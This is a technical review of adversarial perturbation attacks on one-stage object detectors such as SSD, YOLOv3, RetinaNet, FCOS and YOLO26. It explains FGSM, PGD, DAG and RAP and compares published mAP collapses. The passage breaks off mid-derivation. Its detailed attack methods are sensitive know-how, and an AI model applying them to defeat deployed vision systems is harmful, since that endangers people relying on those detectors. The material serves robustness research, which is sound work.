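# Loss-Maximising Attacks on One-Stage Object Detectors

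## How one-stage detectors predict, and what an adversarial perturbation is

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "car" or "dog" and a score. Most modern detectors are neural networks, broadly either two-stage or one-stage. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might hold an object, then classifies and refines each region. A one-stage detector predicts boxes and classes at every location of its internal feature maps in a single pass, without a proposal step, which makes it fast enough for video.

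Detectors of both kinds can fail on images that look ordinary. Someone who has the network's weights can calculate a change to each pixel that is too small to notice but increases the network's errors. In a loss-maximising attack on a one-stage detector, the attacker takes a loss, often the one that training reduced, sums it over the locations where the detector predicts, and alters the whole image slightly to increase that sum. The detector then misses objects, reports objects that are not there, or assigns the wrong class. Because the sum runs over the detector's raw predictions, the attack depends heavily on how many there are, how the detector filters them, and which ones the loss counts.

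### One image through SSD

*SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector whose smaller version, SSD300, takes an image of 300 × 300 pixels. The image first passes through a backbone, a stack of convolutional layers borrowed from an image classifier. Each layer slides small filters across its input and produces a grid called a feature map, each cell of which is called a location. Deeper maps have fewer cells, and each cell depends on a larger patch of the image.

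SSD300 predicts from six maps, which measure 38, 19, 10, 5, 3 and 1 cells on a side. The fine maps serve small objects and the coarse ones large objects. Every location carries four or six default boxes, preset shapes of various sizes and proportions that most other detectors call anchors. For each default box the network outputs four numbers that shift and stretch it to fit an object, and one score per class, with "background" as a class of its own. The count of candidate boxes follows directly:

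4 × 38² + 6 × 19² + 6 × 10² + 6 × 5² + 4 × 3² + 4 × 1² = 8,732

On PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 classes, the detector outputs 25 numbers per box and 218,300 per image, regardless of what the image shows.

Nearly all of these candidates are useless, and two filters remove them. The confidence threshold discards every box whose score is too low; Liu and colleagues set it at 0.01. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box of a class, deletes the other boxes of that class that overlap it strongly, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two 100 × 100 pixel boxes of the same class, one shifted 20 pixels sideways, share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. This is above SSD's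 cut-off of 0.45, so NMS would delete the lower-scoring box. NMS takes longer when more boxes pass the confidence threshold. In SSD300 it took about 1.7 milliseconds per image, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for all the layers Liu and colleagues added to the backbone.

A one-stage detector can make so many predictions because they share nearly all their computation. The backbone runs once and accounts for about 80% of the network's time. The predictors on top of it are 3 × 3 filters, and each map uses the same filter weights at all of its locations, so each extra location requires only one more application of a small filter. A two-stage detector also shares its backbone, but then does separate work for each region. Its first stage cuts the possible locations down to one or two thousand proposals, with a round of NMS to prune them, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes.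 The second stage pools features for each proposal and classifies it.

SSD is much faster than Faster R-CNN, though the usual comparison somewhat favours SSD because its images are smaller. Liu and colleagues, processing one image at a time, measured 46 frames per second for SSD300 and 7 for Faster R-CNN, at similar accuracy. Faster R-CNN processed images of roughly 1000 × 600 pixels, which have almost seven times as many pixels as SSD300's. SSD512, whose input is closer to that resolution, ran at 19 frames per second.

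### How training matches boxes to objects

Training needs a target for each of the 8,732 candidates, while the person who labelled the image drew perhaps five boxes. Every detector therefore has an assignment rule. In SSD, each object gets the default box that overlaps it best, plus any other default box whose IoU with it exceeds 0.5, so one object can own many boxes. The loss is

L = (1/N) × (L_class + α × L_loc)

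where N is the number of matched boxes and α a weight. The localisation loss covers matched boxes only, since a box on empty background has no correct coordinates. The classification loss covers the matched boxes and some of the background. Liu and colleagues sorted the unmatched boxes by their loss and kept the worst ones, at most three for each matched box. If an image has 20 matched boxes, then 60 background boxes count and about 8,650 contribute nothing. An attacker who reuses this loss inherits that selection.

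The original YOLO, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), used a much coarser grid of 7 × 7 cells with two boxes each, 98 boxes in all. The cell that contains an object's centre is responsible for detecting it, and the object is assigned to whichever of that cell's boxes currently fits it better. Each box has a confidence score, whose target is the probability that the box contains any object times the IoU between the box and that object. Each cell also has a set of class probabilities, conditional on an object being there. At test time the detector multiplies the confidence score by the class probabilities, so an attack can suppress a detection by lowering either factor.

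*YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) moved to three feature maps with three anchors per location, and turned the confidence score into a yes-or-no prediction called objectness. On COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 classes, each anchor yields 85 numbers: four coordinates, one objectness score and 80 class scores. For a 416 × 416 pixel input, the review *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024) lists maps of 52, 26 and 13 cells on a side, so there are 3 × (52² + 26² + 13²) = 10,647 candidate boxes.

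YOLOv3 assigns anchors to objects more strictly than SSD does. It gives each object only the best-fitting anchor. Other anchors that overlap the object by more than 0.5 don't contribute to the loss, and the rest incur only an objectness loss with a target of zero. On an empty patch of road, an attack can therefore raise YOLOv3's training loss only by raising objectness, and the predicted class doesn't affect the loss there.

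### Focal loss, and detection without anchors

One-stage detectors were less accurate than two-stage ones for some years. In *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) attributed this to the large number of easy background boxes during training. Their detector, RetinaNet, trains with a severe imbalance of this kind. It predicts from a feature pyramid, a set of five maps in which coarse, deep features are merged into the finer ones, and places nine anchors at each location (three sizes times three proportions). This gives about 100,000 anchors per image. Anchors with an IoU of at least 0.5 with an object are assigned to that object, those below 0.4 are background, and those in between are ignored. All object and background anchors enter the classification loss, without the selection of hard cases used in SSD.

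What keeps the background from swamping the objects is the shape of the loss. Write pₜ for the probability that the network gives to the right answer. The ordinary cross-entropy loss is −log(pₜ). Focal loss multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes sure and right:

FL(pₜ) = −αₜ × (1 − pₜ)ᵞ × log(pₜ)

Lin and colleagues got their best results with γ = 2 and a weight α of 0.25 for objects. Ignoring α, 100,000 background anchors with pₜ = 0.9 would have a total cross-entropy of about 10,500, compared with 2.3 for one badly missed object with pₜ = 0.1. Focal loss would cut the background total a hundredfold, to about 105, while the missed object would still contribute 1.9. In practice, most background anchors have a pₜ much closer to 1, so each adds almost nothing to the loss. Replacing a weighted cross-entropy with focal loss raised average precision on COCO from 31.1 to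 34.0 in an otherwise identical network.

An attacker cares more about the slope of the loss than about its value. At pₜ = 0.9, the slope of cross-entropy with respect to the network's raw score is 0.1, while that of focal loss with γ = 2 is 0.0029, about 35 times smaller. At pₜ = 0.5 the slopes are much closer, at 0.5 and 0.3. An attack that maximises RetinaNet's own loss therefore starts with a gradient that comes largely from anchors the network was already unsure about, and relatively little from the confident ones. Lin and colleagues found a similar concentration in the loss itself. When they sampled about ten million background windows from a trained model, a small fraction of them accounted for the vast majority of the background loss.

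*FCOS* (Tian et al., 2019) showed that detectors can work without anchors. Each location predicts its distances to the left, top, right and bottom sides of the object's box. Any location inside an object's box counts as positive for that object, and where two boxes overlap, the smaller one is used. FCOS divides objects by size among five maps with spacings of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 pixels. A 640 × 640 pixel image therefore gives 80² + 40² + 20² + 10² + 5² = 8,525 candidates, compared with 76,725 if each location had nine anchors.

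Locations near the edge of an object tended to produce poor boxes, so FCOS has an extra output called centre-ness. Its target, for distances l, t, r and b to the four sides, is

√( min(l, r)/max(l, r) × min(t, b)/max(t, b) )

Centre-ness equals 1 at the centre of the box and falls to 0 at its edge. A location at the same height as the centre but a quarter of the way across the box scores √(1/3), or 0.58. FCOS multiplies the class score by centre-ness before ranking the boxes, so NMS tends to discard off-centre boxes. The final score is again a product, so an attacker can also lower it by reducing centre-ness.

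Anchor-based and anchor-free detectors differ less than their names suggest. *Bridging the Gap Between Anchor-based and Anchor-free Detection* (2019) compared FCOS with a RetinaNet cut down to one anchor per location, which makes the two networks almost the same. With the training refinements that came with FCOS, RetinaNet reached an average precision of 37.0, compared with 37.8 for FCOS. The paper traced the remaining gap to the assignment rule, which determines which locations count as positive.

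### One-to-one heads, which need no NMS

In all of these designs except the early YOLOs, training can assign several boxes to one object, so several boxes score highly for it at test time. This is why they need NMS, a hand-designed step that uses one fixed overlap threshold for every scene. *End-to-End Object Detection with Fully Convolutional Network* (2020) identified crowded scenes as a weakness of NMS and proposed training the network so that only one box per object scores highly.

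Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *YOLOv10*, brought this idea into the YOLO family. They trained two heads, meaning two sets of prediction layers, on one shared backbone. Both heads rate how well a prediction matches an object by the same formula:

m = s × pᵅ × IoUᵝ

Here p is the predicted score for the right class, and s is 1 if the location lies inside the object's box and 0 otherwise. With their settings of α = 0.5 and β = 6, IoU affects the rating far more than the class score does. A prediction with p = 0.8 and IoU = 0.9 rates 0.48, while one with p = 0.9 and IoU = 0.7 rates only 0.11. The one-to-many head treats several top-rated predictions per object as positives, which gives the backbone plenty of training signal. The one-to-one head treats only the top-rated prediction as a positive. After training, Wang and colleagues discarded both the one-to-many head and NMS.

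*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this arrangement but leaves both heads usable. For a 640-pixel image, the maps measure 80, 40 and 20 cells on a side, with one prediction per location, which gives 80² + 40² + 20² = 8,400 candidates. By default, the one-to-one head returns at most 300 detections without NMS. The one-to-many head, which learns from up to ten predictions per object, returns all 8,400 and relies on NMS, for slightly higher accuracy. A result "on YOLO26" can therefore refer to either of two rather different ways of filtering candidates. An object smaller than the 8-pixel spacing of the finest map can fall between locations and be assigned no positive prediction, so YOLO26 also enlarges the box of such an object for matching, but not for the coordinates the network learns.

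Without NMS, the network still computes 8,400 scores from the same pixels, and a threshold still decides which of them become detections, so an attacker has no less to target.

| Detector and input size | Candidate boxes | Boxes in the classification loss | Boxes in the localisation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO, 448 pixels | 98 | Confidence: all. Class: cells that hold an object | One per object |
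| SSD300, 300 pixels | 8,732 | Matched boxes, and up to three hard background boxes for each | Matched boxes |
| YOLOv3, 416 pixels | 10,647 | Objectness: all except near misses. Class: one per object | One per object |
| RetinaNet, 600 pixels | about 100,000 | All except those with IoU between 0.4 and 0.5 | Anchors with IoU of 0.5 or more |
| FCOS, 640 pixels | 8,525 | All | Locations inside an object's box, on the map for its size |
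| YOLO26, 640 pixels | 8,400 | All | One per object, or up to ten, depending on the head |

### Mean average precision

Most studies of attacks report the damage as a fall in mean average precision (mAP), which is the mean of average precision (AP) over classes. To compute AP for one class, the evaluator sorts all detections of that class in the test set by score and goes down the list. A detection is correct if its IoU with an object of that class reaches a set threshold and no higher-scoring detection has been matched to that object. At each point in the list, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

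Only the ranking of correct and false detections affects AP, a property Redmon and Farhadi criticised. Suppose there are two objects and three detections, two correct and one false. AP is 100% if the false detection has the lowest score, 83% if it ranks second, and 67% if it ranks first (under the common convention that each level of recall takes the best precision found at that level or beyond). False boxes that score below every true one don't lower mAP, though they may cause many problems in a system that acts on every box above a threshold of, say, 0.25. A perturbation can therefore do more practical harm than its mAP figure suggests.

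mAP also has more than one definition. PASCAL VOC uses a single IoU threshold of 0.5, while COCO averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which favours tight boxes. YOLOv3 at 608 pixels scores 57.9% by the first method and 33.0% by the second on the same COCO images. The best RetinaNet scores 61.1% and 40.8%. Even two programs meant to compute the same metric can give different results, and *Can Large Language Models Optimize Pretrained Neural Network Weights?* (2026) includes this caution about its own tests of YOLO26. Falls in mAP from different papers are comparable only when the metric, the images and the settings match.

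### Perturbations, budgets and gradient steps

An adversarial perturbation, written δ, is a pattern of small pixel changes that differs from random noise because it is computed to make a network err. The detector receives x + δ instead of the image x, and its weights don't change. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) compared a perturbation with random noise on a small YOLOv10 model, using an attack designed to create false detections. The model returned 7.5 detections per frame on clean images, 7.3 and 7.7 under two kinds of random noise, and 10.5 under an optimised perturbation of the same maximum size as the noise. They used only six frames and call the result indicative.

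The perturbation budget ε limits how large δ may be. Under an L∞ budget, no value in the image may change by more than ε. A common choice is 8/255. Digital images store each colour channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget allows each channel to shift by up to eight levels. An L2 budget instead limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the changes in a few pixels.

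The two norms are hard to compare, because a size in one can't be converted to the other without knowing how the changes are spread. An image of 640 × 640 pixels has 1,228,800 channel values. If every one of them changes by 8/255, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the L2 size of the perturbation is about 35. Turning about 400 pixels from pure black to pure white and leaving the rest alone gives the same L2 size, but anyone would notice that change.

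To find a good δ, the attacker needs to know how the loss changes with each pixel. An attacker with white-box access, which means having the detector's weights, can readily compute this using backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, written ∇ₓL. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor this gradient. Even with white-box access, thresholding and NMS are an obstacle, because their hard keep-or-discard decisions provide no useful gradient. Attackers therefore compute their loss on the raw candidate boxes, before any filtering. Gu and colleagues had to extract these boxes from inside the detectors, since the standard software returns only processed output.

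The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

Every channel value moves by the full budget ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The attack uses only the gradient's sign because, for small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum of gᵢ × δᵢ over all channel values i, where gᵢ is the gradient at value i and δᵢ is the change to that value. If each δᵢ must lie between −ε and ε, this sum is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. This would be the best possible attack if the loss were linear, but it isn't, so a full-sized step can overshoot.

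Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size s and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + s × sign(∇ₓL) )

The projection Π clips every value to within ε of the original image and to the valid range of 0 to 255. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, this version increases the loss. The update used by Gu and colleagues has a minus sign because they define an attack loss to be minimised. They used steps of 2/255 and 40 iterations on the YOLO models, so each perturbed image required 40 forward and 40 backward passes through the network.

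For example, a channel value might start at 120, with a budget of eight levels and steps of two. If the first gradient is +0.003, the value rises to 122, just as it would with a gradient of +3. Three more positive gradients raise it to 128. A fifth would raise it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient then turns negative, because changes elsewhere in the image have altered how this pixel affects the loss, the value drops to 126. FGSM would have moved the value to 128 in a single step and left it there. A value that starts at 254 cannot rise above 255, whatever the budget.

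In detectors, the loss function can also change between steps, when the gradient is recomputed. SSD's training loss reselects the background boxes with the highest loss each time, and YOLOv10's matching formula depends on the current predictions. An attacker who runs the training code unaltered may therefore be summing over different boxes at different steps.

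## From attacks on region proposals to attacks on the whole detection loss, 2017 to 2019

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, appear to have been the first to attack object detectors on a large test set. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), used a custom loss instead of the training loss to attack Faster R-CNN and networks for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. They observed that both tasks involve classifying many targets in one image, which are pixels in segmentation and region proposals in a two-stage detector. DAG's loss adds up one term per target, so that a single perturbation works against all of them. Within two years, attackers had applied the same idea to one-stage detectors, where they could simply use the loss that training had minimised.

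### Dense Adversary Generation

DAG starts by giving each target a wrong class to aim for. For every image it draws a random permutation of the classes that leaves no class in its own place. If the permutation sends "dog" to "train", every proposal on a dog in that image gets "train" as its wrong label. Each target n then has a true class lₙ and a wrong class l′ₙ, and the loss is

L = Σₙ [ f(lₙ) − f(l′ₙ) ]

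Here f(c) is the network's raw score for class c on that target, before softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The attack minimises L, which lowers the true class's score and raises the wrong class's score. The gradient of this loss with respect to the raw scores is constant, unlike that of cross-entropy, so confident detections influence the perturbation as much as doubtful ones.

At each step, DAG sums the gradient only over the targets that the network still classifies correctly. If the correct label is "dog", a proposal with raw scores of 8 for "dog" and 1 for "train" contributes to the sum, but one with 5 for "dog" and 6 for "train" does not, because the network already misclassifies it. It would rejoin the sum if a later step made "dog" the highest score again. Each step therefore changes the perturbation in a direction that harms the detections that are still correct.

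The update divides the summed gradient r, taken in the direction that lowers L, by its largest absolute entry:

x ← x + 0.5 × r / max|r|

The channel value with the largest gradient moves by half a level out of 255, and the others move in proportion, so a value with a tenth of that gradient moves by 0.05 levels. FGSM and PGD would move both by the same amount. DAG also has no budget and no projection. It keeps the perturbation small by taking small steps and stopping once the network gets every target wrong, or after 150 steps. On two Faster R-CNN models it needed 41 and 47 steps on average, and fewer than 1% of images failed to converge within 150. Getting every target wrong is harder in segmentation of busy street scenes. According to *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (2022), DAG's released code stops once 99% of the pixels are wrong, because the attack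 rarely reaches all of them even after hundreds of steps.

Detection posed a further problem because perturbing an image leaves its pixels in place but changes the proposals, and the network may classify the new ones correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore loosened the NMS that prunes the proposals, raising its IoU cut-off from 0.70 to 0.90. This increased the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000. With a set this dense, almost any new proposal lies within a few pixels of one that the attack has already covered, and they expected the misclassification to spread to such neighbours. Their measurements support this, since the attack became stronger as the cut-off rose.

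DAG keeps only the proposals that have an IoU above 0.1 with an object and a score above 0.1 for that object's class. It leaves the labels of background targets unchanged, so it doesn't push the detector to find objects in the background.

On the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, DAG cut the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone (a 16-layer image classifier) from 69.1 to 5.9. The same detector trained on more data fell from 72.1 to 3.4. The root-mean-square change across the detectors tested was only 0.4 to 0.7 levels per pixel. Shuffling the rows and columns of the perturbation, which preserves the size of the changes but destroys their pattern, left the first detector's mAP at 68.7.

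In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) obtained a similar result on their own Faster R-CNN, whose mAP fell from 67.4 to 3.6. The largest change to any pixel value was about six levels. The attack took about eight seconds per image, compared with 0.14 seconds for ordinary detection.

### RAP, an attack on the proposal network

DAG attacks the classification of proposals. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, went one stage further back and attacked the region proposal network (RPN), the part of Faster R-CNN that produces them. Their method, RAP, has a loss with two parts. The label loss lowers the score that says a proposal contains an object. The shape loss spoils the four offsets that fit the proposal to the object:

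L = Σⱼ zⱼ × [ log(sⱼ) + (Δxⱼ − τ)² + (Δyⱼ − τ)² + (Δwⱼ − τ)² + (Δhⱼ − τ)² ]

In this formula, sⱼ is the object score of proposal j, the Δ terms are its predicted offsets, and τ is a very large offset that the attack pushes them towards. zⱼ is 1 for proposals that overlap an object by more than 0.1 and score above 0.4, and 0 for the rest. Minimising L therefore lowers the scores of good proposals and shifts them to the wrong place.

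Li and colleagues set τ to 100,000. Taken literally, their formula then gives each shape term a slope of about −200,000, while the slope of the label term with respect to the raw object score is below 0.6. The attack adds the two gradients and rescales the total to a fixed L2 length of 30, so the label loss would hardly influence the direction of the step. Unless the code applied weights that the formula omits, RAP was mainly a localisation attack.

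The attack stops after 210 steps, when no good proposals remain, or when distortion pushes the peak signal-to-noise ratio below 30 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about eight intensity levels. Every run used all 210 steps and stayed within the distortion limit. On 3,000 COCO images, the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone fell from 59.2 to 5.1 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and from 47.3 to 3.1 at a threshold of 0.7. With Gaussian noise instead of the attack, the mAP at the 0.5 threshold was 58.7.

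### DAG and RAP on detectors that have no proposals

Published accounts conflict on whether DAG and RAP work on one-stage detectors. Chow and colleagues wrote that DAG applies directly only to two-stage detectors, because it manipulates the NMS inside the RPN, and that RAP can't attack a detector without an RPN. They tested both only on Faster R-CNN. But a year earlier, Zhang and Wang had published results for both attacks on one-stage detectors in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019). Under what they called DAG, SSD's mAP fell to 0.3 and YOLOv3's to 0.1.

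The 2017 DAG procedure, with its loosened NMS, needs an RPN, but the DAG loss can be used without one. The loss needs only a list of boxes, each with a true class and a set of class scores, so the natural way to adapt it to SSD is to use default boxes in place of proposals. This also avoids the problem that the loosened NMS was meant to solve. SSD scores the same default boxes on every image, so a perturbation can change their scores and offsets but can't replace them with a new set.

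RAP carries over to one-stage detectors for a similar reason. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, Li, Bian and colleagues (2018), some of whom had also worked on RAP, treated the RPN and the one-stage detector as the same kind of component. Each predicts scores and offsets for preset boxes in one pass, although the RPN only separates objects from background, while a one-stage detector distinguishes all the classes. They attacked five two-stage and eight one-stage detectors with the same set of losses.

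Zhang and Wang don't say how they adapted DAG or RAP, so the substitution of default boxes is only a likely reconstruction. Wang also co-wrote DAG and would have known the original well. Zhang and Wang's version of DAG certainly had a different update rule, because all their attacks took sign steps, as PGD does, and their results table lists a budget of eight levels for every attack. They don't specify which default boxes counted as targets, whether these included background boxes, or how many steps DAG took. YOLOv3 has no background class and keeps objectness separate from the class scores, so a DAG loss for it could include objectness or leave it out.

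Later attempts to repeat the experiment show how much these choices matter. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, noted that Zhang and Wang had released no official code, and wrote their own implementation of DAG for one-stage detectors. It reduced the mAP of an SSD with a VGG16 backbone from 75.2 to only 29.1. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, ran DAG for 150 steps on the same kind of detector and got an mAP of 4.9. All three groups tested on PASCAL VOC 2007, but their DAG results range from 0.3 to 29.1. Zhang and Wang's 0.3 therefore describes one unpublished adaptation and is weak evidence about the original 2017 algorithm.

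### The training loss as the attack loss

Zhang and Wang found a simpler way to attack SSD by looking for what existing attacks had in common. Every attack they surveyed used some variant of the classification loss, the localisation loss or both. They also distinguished targeted variants, which push the output towards a chosen wrong answer, from untargeted ones, which only push it away from the right answer.

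DAG combines an untargeted and a targeted attack on the class scores, since it lowers the true class and raises a chosen wrong one. They put UEA, from *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (2018), in the same group. UEA trains a separate network to generate the perturbations. RAP combines an untargeted attack on classification with a targeted attack on localisation, because it pulls every offset towards the same large value. The attack by Li, Bian and colleagues is untargeted on both. They replaced RAP's fixed value with the true offset, so each box moves away from its correct position in the direction given by the gradient, and they expected this to work better.

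None of the attacks in the survey used the localisation loss alone. Zhang and Wang tested each loss separately, in the plainest form available. They ran PGD on the image to increase the detector's own classification loss, or its own localisation loss, within an L∞ budget. Dong and colleagues write out the two losses for SSD, here in slightly simplified notation:

L_class = − Σ_matched log p(true class) − Σ_background log p

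L_loc = Σ_matched smoothL1(predicted box − true box)

Here smoothL1 is an error measure that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

The classification loss can rise in two ways. At a matched box, it rises when the probability of the true class falls, which can make the detector miss the object or assign it another class. At a background box, it rises when the probability of "background" falls. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the probability of at least one object class must then rise, and if it rises enough, the detector reports an object that isn't there. An attacker who maximises this loss can therefore get missing, mislabelled and invented objects from the same perturbation, without targeting any of these errors specifically.

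Zhang and Wang illustrate all three errors. With a budget of only two levels, the detector missed a horse and a person, misclassified a dining table, and reported a chair that didn't exist. At a larger budget, it also reported a nonexistent potted plant. Later attacks let the attacker choose which error to cause.

The localisation loss has only the matched term, so an attack on it pushes only on default boxes that already belong to an object.

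An attack that maximises the training loss needs ground-truth labels. Zhang and Wang left out the PASCAL VOC 2012 test set because its labels weren't available to them. An attacker in the field has no labels either, but Li, Bian and colleagues point out that the detector's output on the clean image is an easy substitute. The attack then moves the detector away from its earlier predictions.

### Each attack also harms the other task

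Zhang and Wang attacked the classification and localisation losses of SSD separately, using a single PGD step and a budget of eight levels. Each attack lowered both the share of default boxes that the detector classified correctly and the average IoU between the predicted and true boxes, even though the two losses depend on different outputs of the network. They measured only the default boxes that overlapped an object by more than 0.5, and did so before NMS so that the filtering couldn't mix the two tasks.

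Their explanation is the shared backbone. Write h for the features that the backbone computes, and J for the matrix that describes how each feature changes with each pixel. By the chain rule, the two gradients with respect to the image are

∇ₓL_class = Jᵀ × ∇ₕL_class

∇ₓL_loc = Jᵀ × ∇ₕL_loc

Both gradients contain the same factor J. If the backbone responds unusually strongly to a faint pattern of pixel changes, that pattern gets a large weight in both gradients, and adding it to the image disturbs features that both sets of prediction layers use. The remaining factors, ∇ₕL_class and ∇ₕL_loc, differ, so the two attacks may produce different perturbations.

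The experiment is consistent with this account but doesn't isolate the backbone's role, because Zhang and Wang didn't measure the disturbance inside the network. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) later gave the account some support, finding that detectors needed a backbone pre-trained on adversarial images to become properly robust.

The two gradients agreed only in part. Zhang and Wang plotted the classification gradient against the localisation gradient, entry by entry. The values covered different ranges, and the points didn't fall along the diagonal, where they would have fallen if the gradients had agreed. They also used each attack to generate many perturbed versions of one image, starting from random points within the budget, and plotted the results on a two-dimensional map. The regions covered by the two attacks overlapped but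 had large separate parts. Such a map distorts distances, and this one shows only one image, so it is weaker evidence than the gradient plot.

The mismatch affects any attack on the sum of the losses. Suppose that at one channel value the classification gradient is +0.004 and the localisation gradient is −0.001. Their sum is +0.003, so PGD raises the value, which increases the classification loss and slightly decreases the localisation loss. When the two gradients have opposite signs, PGD moves the value in the direction that increases the loss with the larger gradient.

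To get around this, Zhang and Wang built one perturbation from each loss and kept whichever raised the total loss more. They devised this rule for training more robust detectors, and it gains little as an attack on an undefended SSD. Chen and colleagues measured an mAP of 1.1 with the rule and 1.2 with the classification loss alone. The classification loss already removes nearly all of the accuracy, so combining the losses better can reduce it only slightly further.

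### How far accuracy fell without a defence

For their main experiment, Zhang and Wang trained SSD with a VGG16 backbone on about 16,000 PASCAL VOC images at 300 × 300 pixels and tested it on the 4,952 images of the 2007 test set. They limited the attack to changing each channel value by at most eight levels out of 255, because changes of that size were noticeable but not severe.

The detector's mAP fell from 72.1 on clean images to 1.5 under the classification attack and 0.0 under the localisation attack. The paper's versions of DAG and RAP reduced it to 0.3 and 6.6. With a much smaller budget of two levels, 20 PGD steps still reduced mAP to about 4.

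Taking several steps makes the attack much stronger. Chen and colleagues compared one full-sized step with ten smaller ones at the same budget of eight levels. The single step left SSD at 16.2 under the classification attack and 25.0 under the localisation attack. Ten steps lowered these scores to 1.2 and 4.3. A single step relies on the gradient at the clean image, where a well-trained detector has small losses and many confident predictions. Later steps use gradients from images on which the detector has already begun to fail, where both losses are steeper.

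The collapse on SSD has held up well in repeat experiments. Chen and colleagues and Dong and colleagues each attacked an SSD of their own with a VGG16 backbone, also with a budget of eight levels:

| Study | Clean images | Classification attack | Localisation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | 75.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| Dong and colleagues | 77.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 |

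*mAP on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set, in per cent, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.*

Zhang and Wang found the localisation attack stronger, but both repeats found the classification attack stronger. On COCO, Chen and colleagues found the two nearly equal, at 3.0 for classification and 2.9 for localisation, while Dong and colleagues got 0.4 and 1.8. The detectors were trained differently, and Dong and colleagues left out batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales features and that earlier work had linked to greater vulnerability. The number of PGD steps may also have differed. Attacking either loss is probably enough to ruin an undefended SSD, and which attack does slightly more damage probably depends on details of the setup.

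Zhang and Wang also tested SSD with two other backbones, two detectors derived from SSD, and YOLOv3. Across these five and the original SSD, mAP fell to between 0.1 and 0.5 under DAG and between 6.6 and 8.8 under RAP. These ranges are too narrow for the weakness to be specific to VGG16 or to SSD's particular prediction layers, although all six detectors share the basic one-stage design. On COCO, RAP reduced SSD's mAP from 39.8 to 2.8.

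### Why moving the boxes is enough

A localisation attack contains no term for the class scores, and yet it can reduce mAP to almost nothing. Much of the reason lies in how mAP counts. A detection with the right class and a high score is still false if its box has an IoU below 0.5 with the object, and a fairly modest error is enough for that. If a box has the right size but sits too far to one side by a fraction s of its width, then

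IoU = (1 − s) / (1 + s)

A box shifted horizontally by a third of its width has an IoU of 0.5 with the correct box. Smaller shifts are enough when the error is diagonal, and a box that is off by a fifth of its width and a fifth of its height has an IoU of 0.47. A box with the correct centre but 1.5 times the correct width and height has an IoU of 0.44. Li, Bian and colleagues also pointed out that both two-stage and one-stage detectors can classify perfectly and still fail because their boxes have moved.

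Each such box counts as two errors. Suppose SSD finds a dog with a score of 0.95 and the attack moves the box until its IoU with the dog is 0.47. The evaluator records a missed dog and a false detection, which ranks near the top of the list because the class score is still high. If the attack does this to every dog in the test set, AP for the class is zero, however high the scores are.

NMS can make matters worse because it ranks boxes by score and ignores how well they fit. Suppose one box on the dog has a score of 0.90 but the attack has displaced it to an IoU of 0.45, and another has a score of 0.80 and still has an IoU of 0.70. If the two boxes overlap by more than SSD's cut-off, NMS keeps the displaced box and deletes the good one. An attack therefore needs to move only the highest-scoring box on an object. If it scatters the boxes so widely that they no longer overlap, NMS keeps them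 all as additional false detections. Zhang and Wang gave both this coupling through NMS and the shared backbone as explanations for why an attack on one task can defeat the whole detector.

The localisation attack also changes the class scores, lowering classification accuracy through the shared features. None of these studies separated the three effects, for example by combining the perturbed boxes with the clean class scores and recomputing mAP, so it is unclear how much of the fall in mAP comes from misplaced boxes and how much from wrong classes.

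Dong and colleagues found that the classification attack raised classification loss far more than the localisation attack raised localisation loss, and concluded that classification is the more fragile task. But the two losses have different units, and mAP counts a detection as correct only if its IoU meets a threshold, so a small rise in localisation loss can turn a correct detection into a false one. A threshold of 0.5 is also lenient. At 0.75, a sideways error of one seventh of the box's width is enough to make a detection false.

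## Why one small perturbation disturbs many locations, 2018 and 2019

An attacker has to disturb thousands of predictions with one set of pixels. Classification and localisation share a backbone, and so do the predictions at different locations. Each pixel therefore has some influence over many predictions, and the attacker can compute a single gradient for all of them. Sharing a backbone also makes the attack harder, because a change that harms one prediction can help the one beside it.

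### One backward pass for every location

Write the attack loss as a sum of K terms, one for each location that it counts:

L(x) = L₁(x) + L₂(x) + … + L_K(x)

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

g = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K

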